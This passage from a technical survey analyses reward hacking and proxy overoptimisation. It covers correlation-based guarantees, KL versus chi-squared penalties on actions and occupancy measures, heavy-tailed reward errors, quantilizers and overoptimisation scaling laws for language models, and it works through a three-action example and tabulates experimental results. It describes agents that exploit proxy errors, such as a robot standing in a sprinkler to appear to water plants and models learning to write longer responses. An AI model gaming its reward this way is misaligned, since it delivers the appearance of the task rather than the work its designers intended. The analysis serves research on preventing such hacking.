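In the running example, the true reward is (3, 2, 0) and the reference policy picks actions uniformly. The proxy (2, 3, 0) has a correlation of 0.79 with the true reward. Optimising this proxy means always taking action 2, which earns a true reward of 2. This is more than the 1.67 the reference policy earns, so the proxy is not hackable. The earlier learned reward (3, 2, 4) has a correlation of 0.73 under its own reference policy, (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). It is hackable, because optimising it means always taking action 3, which earns a true reward of 0, while its reference policy earns 2.48.

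A high correlation does not rule out hacking. In the earlier coin-toss example, where the proxy-optimal policy always takes the worst action, the correlation under a uniform reference policy is 0.9997.

### A lower bound on the true gain

Correlation does give a guarantee when the policy stays close enough to the reference. Let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. Standardise each reward by subtracting its average under that policy and dividing by its standard deviation, and call the results Z₀ and Z₁. The standardised proxy then splits into a part along the true reward and a remainder:

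Z₁ = r·Z₀ + W.

Under the reference policy, W has an average of zero, a variance of 1 − r² and no correlation with Z₀. Averaging both sides over the states and actions that another policy π visits turns the left side into the gain in proxy return over the reference, divided by σ₁, and the first term on the right into r times the gain in true return, divided by σ₀. The only unknown is the average of W under π.

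How far that average can move depends on how different the two policies are. The chi-squared divergence measures this as

χ² = the sum of (η(s, a) − η_ref(s, a))² / η_ref(s, a) over all s and a,

where η and η_ref are the occupancy measures of π and the reference, scaled to sum to 1. This equals C(π) − 1, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient used earlier for learned rewards. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of W under π is at most √(1 − r²)·√χ². Rearranging gives

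(true gain)/σ₀ ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ₁ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

This is Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues, with the same constants. It requires that π never does anything the reference policy never does, because χ² would otherwise be infinite.

For the proxy (2, 3, 0) and the uniform reference, σ₀ and σ₁ are both 1.25 and √(1 − r²) is 0.62. Always taking action 2 raises the proxy return by 1.33 and has a χ² of 2, so the true return must rise by at least 0.31. It rises by 0.33. For the policy (0.4, 0.6, 0), where the angle-based rule stopped training, χ² is 0.56, so the true return must rise by at least 0.45. It rises by 0.73.

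*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. The same result follows from splitting the true reward instead of the proxy. Part of the policy's divergence from the reference went into raising the proxy return, and this part cannot also move the remainder. Writing g for the proxy gain divided by σ₁, the bound becomes

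(true gain)/σ₀ ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

The following table compares the two bounds with the actual change in true return.

| Reference policy and proxy | New policy | Chi-squared bound | Tighter bound | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, (2, 3, 0) | Always action 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Uniform, (2, 3, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 50%, 49%, 1%, (3, 2, 4) | Always action 1 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
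| 50%, 49%, 1%, (3, 2, 4) | Always action 3 | −3.03 | −2.48 | −2.48 |

With three actions, only two true rewards have a given size and correlation with the proxy. The tighter bound is exact in three rows because the actual true reward is the worse of the two there. In the first row, the other candidate is about (0.14, 2.71, 0), and always taking action 2 would gain 1.76 under it.

A designer can train the agent to maximise either bound. With the uniform reference, maximising the chi-squared bound leads to (0.32, 0.68, 0), with a true return of 2.32. Maximising the tighter bound leads to (0.4, 0.6, 0), with a true return of 2.4. Under a uniform reference, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, so maximising the tighter bound is the same problem as maximising the regularised objective of Karwowski and colleagues.

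These results guarantee improvement over the reference policy, so the limit they place on regret depends on how good that policy is. The uniform policy's regret is 1.33, so a guaranteed gain of 0.45 leaves a regret of at most 0.88, and the actual regret is 0.6.

The bound can also fail to guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both returns but no policy has a positive lower bound. Maximising the bound there leaves the agent with the reference policy. Their constructions include states where the proxy varies but the agent's actions make no difference, which lowers the correlation without affecting any decision. In the coin example, the lack of a guarantee is correct, because the proxy-optimal policy loses 1.67, close to the maximum loss of 1.86 that the bound allows.

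Both bounds depend on the correlation r and rise with it, so overestimating r overstates the guarantee. A designer can estimate r by collecting true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. However, as with error on a test set, the designer would see no problem with (3, 2, 4) if the sample missed action 3.

### What the penalty should measure

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in the occupancy measure instead, because a slight change in behaviour at every step can lead the agent to quite different states.

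Suppose γ is 0.999 and a reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of falling into a trap it can never leave. The reference policy spends half of its discounted time in the trap. A policy that doubles this chance has a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.0004 per step outside the trap, but it spends two thirds of its discounted time inside. The paper uses a similar construction to prove that a broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, cannot guarantee an improvement in true return in every environment.

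The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response to a prompt, because its response does not affect which prompt comes next. They are probably no longer equivalent when a model holds long conversations or uses tools, since the replies it receives then depend on what it did before.

The other choice is whether to use a KL or a chi-squared penalty. The policy that maximises the learned reward R₁ minus β times the KL divergence gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(R₁/β), as Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) restate in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. The chi-squared penalty from the bound is λ√χ², with λ = σ₁√(1 − r²). The next table applies both penalties to the learned reward (3, 2, 4).

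| Penalty | Resulting policy | True return |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| KL, β = 0.25 | (0.47, 0.01, 0.52) | 1.44 |
| KL, β = 0.8 | (0.74, 0.21, 0.05) | 2.64 |
| Chi-squared, λ = 0.36 | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | 2.86 |
| Chi-squared, λ = 0.18 | (0.92, 0, 0.08) | 2.75 |
| Agent keeps the reference policy | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 2.48 |

The value β = 0.8 is about the best possible for KL here, and λ = 0.36 is the value from the theorem. The learned reward puts action 3 as far above action 1 as action 1 is above action 2. Weakening the KL penalty therefore raises the odds of action 3 over action 1 by the same factor as the odds of action 1 over action 2. The chi-squared penalty divides by the reference probability, so it penalises rare actions much more heavily, and the agent can stop taking action 2 completely before it takes action 3 often. If λ is below about 0.1, however, the penalty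 is too weak and the agent always takes action 3.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. Three were the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations of Pan and colleagues. The fourth trained a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The fifth was a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training without a penalty produced a policy with less true reward than the reference. The table gives the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

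| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | as on actions | 6.86 |
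| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

The insulin results show most clearly why occupancy matters. Penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference, because a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalties on occupancy achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

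The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. The difference is large only in the tomato environment, and for the language model it is within the variation between runs. When the penalty was based only on which states the agent visited, KL did better than chi-squared in the COVID environment. Laidlaw and colleagues also find that chi-squared works over a wider range of penalty strengths than KL. This matters because they chose the best strength using the true return, which a designer with only a proxy cannot do.

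*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* repeated the tests with its own objective. Its policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and their true returns remained competitive. Part of the improvement came from comparing occupancy measures more accurately. Both methods use a classifier for this, but the original method stopped training it too early, so its policies still visited places that the reference policy never did. Training the classifier for longer reduced these visits under the original objective too.

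The same paper offers a variant for designers who know which features the true reward depends on but not their weights. It gave the best results on rewards built from the expected features, but lost its advantage when the true reward used others. Both versions still require the designer to choose r. The paper chose it by trying several values and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This procedure tunes the method but provides no evidence about the actual correlation.

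### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty has a more basic weakness when the proxy occasionally overrates something enormously. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as the true reward plus an error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of it exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Then some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy return and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, but a true return no better than the reference's.

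The construction makes huge errors slightly more common by raising the probability of errors above a threshold t to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average error, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) · log(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. With heavy tails, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows.

The table compares errors with a power-law tail, P = 1/t³, and errors with an exponential tail, P = e^(−t). In every row, the average error rises by about 15 in the power-law case and 10 in the exponential case.

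| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, power-law errors | KL, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With power-law errors, the agent can get the same gain in proxy return with almost no penalty by exploiting rarer and larger errors. No value of β prevents this, because the penalised objective has no upper limit. A chi-squared penalty does prevent it here, since χ² rises from about 10,000 in the first row to a million in the last. But the chi-squared bound requires the errors to have finite variance. If P were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite and χ² would also tend to zero.

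With light tails, a small KL divergence does limit the average error. If the error is also independent of the true reward, the KL-optimal policy does well. It weights each response by e^(R₁/β), which is the product of a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. Because the two are independent, the factor for the error has no effect on the distribution of the true reward. The policy therefore earns exactly as much true reward as if it had optimised the true reward with the same β, although its KL divergence is larger. As β falls to zero, the true return grows without limit if the true reward has no upper limit. (The printed theorem covers all light tails, but it needs tails thinner than exponential, such as normal ones. With exponential errors, the penalised objective is infinite once β is small enough.)

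Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. A KL divergence of K then gives a true gain of √K, compared with √(2K) for a perfect proxy. The error makes the gain smaller, but the true reward never falls as K increases.

Independence is a strong assumption, and having an error that averages zero at every level of true reward is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then selects for large errors, so the true reward never gets beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among responses with large errors, those with a true reward near 1 reach any given proxy reward most easily.)

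To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One, with 7 billion parameters, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The results for random text were less clear. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but raise the average reward by only 0.026. This suggests light tails, although a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The researchers therefore attribute the overoptimisation seen in language models to dependence between the error and the true reward.

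A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this would be unsuitable where extreme outcomes matter. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### Quantilizers

Limiting how much more likely any action can become than under the trusted policy gives protection, and the average error only has to be finite. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers work this way. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a quantilizer sorts the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of what the base distribution would do.

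Quantilizing makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. So for any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designer does not know what the cost is. Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected utility among methods with this guarantee.

In the running example, where the learned reward is (3, 2, 4), the cost is the overestimate of 4 on action 3, and the reference policy's expected cost is 0.04.

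| q | Policy | Expected cost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.04 | 2.48 |
| 0.5 | (0.98, 0, 0.02) | 0.08 | 2.94 |
| 0.1 | (0.90, 0, 0.10) | 0.40 | 2.70 |
| 0.01 | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 |

The cost reaches its upper limit in every row. With q = 0.5 the quantilizer does better than either penalty above, because it takes the top actions in the same proportions as the reference policy. It does this well only because the reference policy takes the best action half the time. If good actions are as rare as harmful ones, no value of q separates them.

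*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect the method to work. People who write a reward may forget some failures, but they are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. If the base distribution imitates those people, the failures missing from the reward should be rare in it.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes by adding a penalty to the reward. It shows that, under ordinary discounting, the best policy can follow the same rule at every step, and it gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

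### Limiting how many rewards are corrupt

The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues, described at the start, rules out useful guarantees when the reward can be distorted in any way. They also studied the case where only a limited number of states have a corrupt reward. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that there are plenty of good states, meaning that for any threshold δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

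Even then, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose nearly everything, since the highest observed reward may be in a corrupt state. Reasoning about which states might be corrupt doesn't reliably help. Their quantilising agent instead explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least a share 1 − δ of all states qualify. If a share c of all states is corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is therefore at most c/(1 − δ), and any other choice earns at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c, which gives

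regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √c)².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06.

Other ways of randomising may not help. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that weights its choice of action by observed reward ends up in the corrupt state about 99% of the time. The quantilising agent picks one of the two states at random, so it avoids the corrupt one half the time. If the agent can't stay in one state, it has to choose among policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states. Everitt and colleagues describe such an agent but consider it impractical to build.

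Better data can remove the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, where the signal may be corrupt. If it can also learn about the state from elsewhere, for example by asking a supervisor in a safe laboratory, it can find the true reward. Without a safe state, it needs reports from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt, so that accurate reports outnumber false ones.

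### Overoptimisation curves for language models

Researchers can measure how much optimisation a reward model withstands by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. The gold model labels responses, a smaller proxy learns from the labels, and the language model optimises the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward follows these curves:

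- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)
- Best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy, which makes the gold reward predictable. With both methods, the gold reward rises at first and then falls. The gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-N, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

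Reinforcement learning required more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the model, and also more to overoptimise it. The same KL divergence can therefore be safe with one method and harmful with the other. The relation between the proxy score and the gold score was similar for both methods, so the proxy score may be easier to compare across them.

In one experiment, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty gave no better trade-off than training without one and stopping at the same divergence. The penalty's large benefit in the table from Laidlaw and colleagues is consistent with this, because the run without a penalty continued well past its peak.

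Methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these judgements with half the error of a quadratic curve. Models trained this way often learn to write longer responses. Correcting the objective for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

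Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If the designer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the true gain is at most

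σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two limits have separate explanations. A KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K), whatever the policy knows. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the policy cannot do better on average than choosing the best of those.

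Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation brings no further gain and can only exploit errors. The KL limit should therefore grow with that logarithm, so doubling the data justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the largest possible gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons across 1,000 prompts. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward, for both best-of-N and a method that reweights responses by their learned reward. It fitted better than growth in proportion to the amount of data or its square root. The rule gives a limit on the gain but doesn't predict how far the true reward falls after the peak. It also assumes normally distributed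 rewards, so it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed case.

Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so the quantilizer's cost bound applies with N in place of 1/q. The KL divergence from the trusted policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.9 for a thousand samples. In the running example, best-of-4 has a true return of 2.82, while a quantilizer with q = 0.25, which has the same bound, reaches 2.88.

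Increasing N from 1 to 2 doubles the limit on the loss of true reward, so designers may want finer control. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies soft best-of-N, which picks among the samples at random, favouring those with a higher learned reward, instead of always taking the top one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps ordinary best-of-N but makes the reward pessimistic by lowering the score of unfamiliar responses. This reverses the idea behind curiosity-driven agents, which seek out situations that their models predict poorly. The method works with a single existing reward model, without retraining it. Averaging several reward models is a common alternative, but in experiments the paper cites, this reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it.
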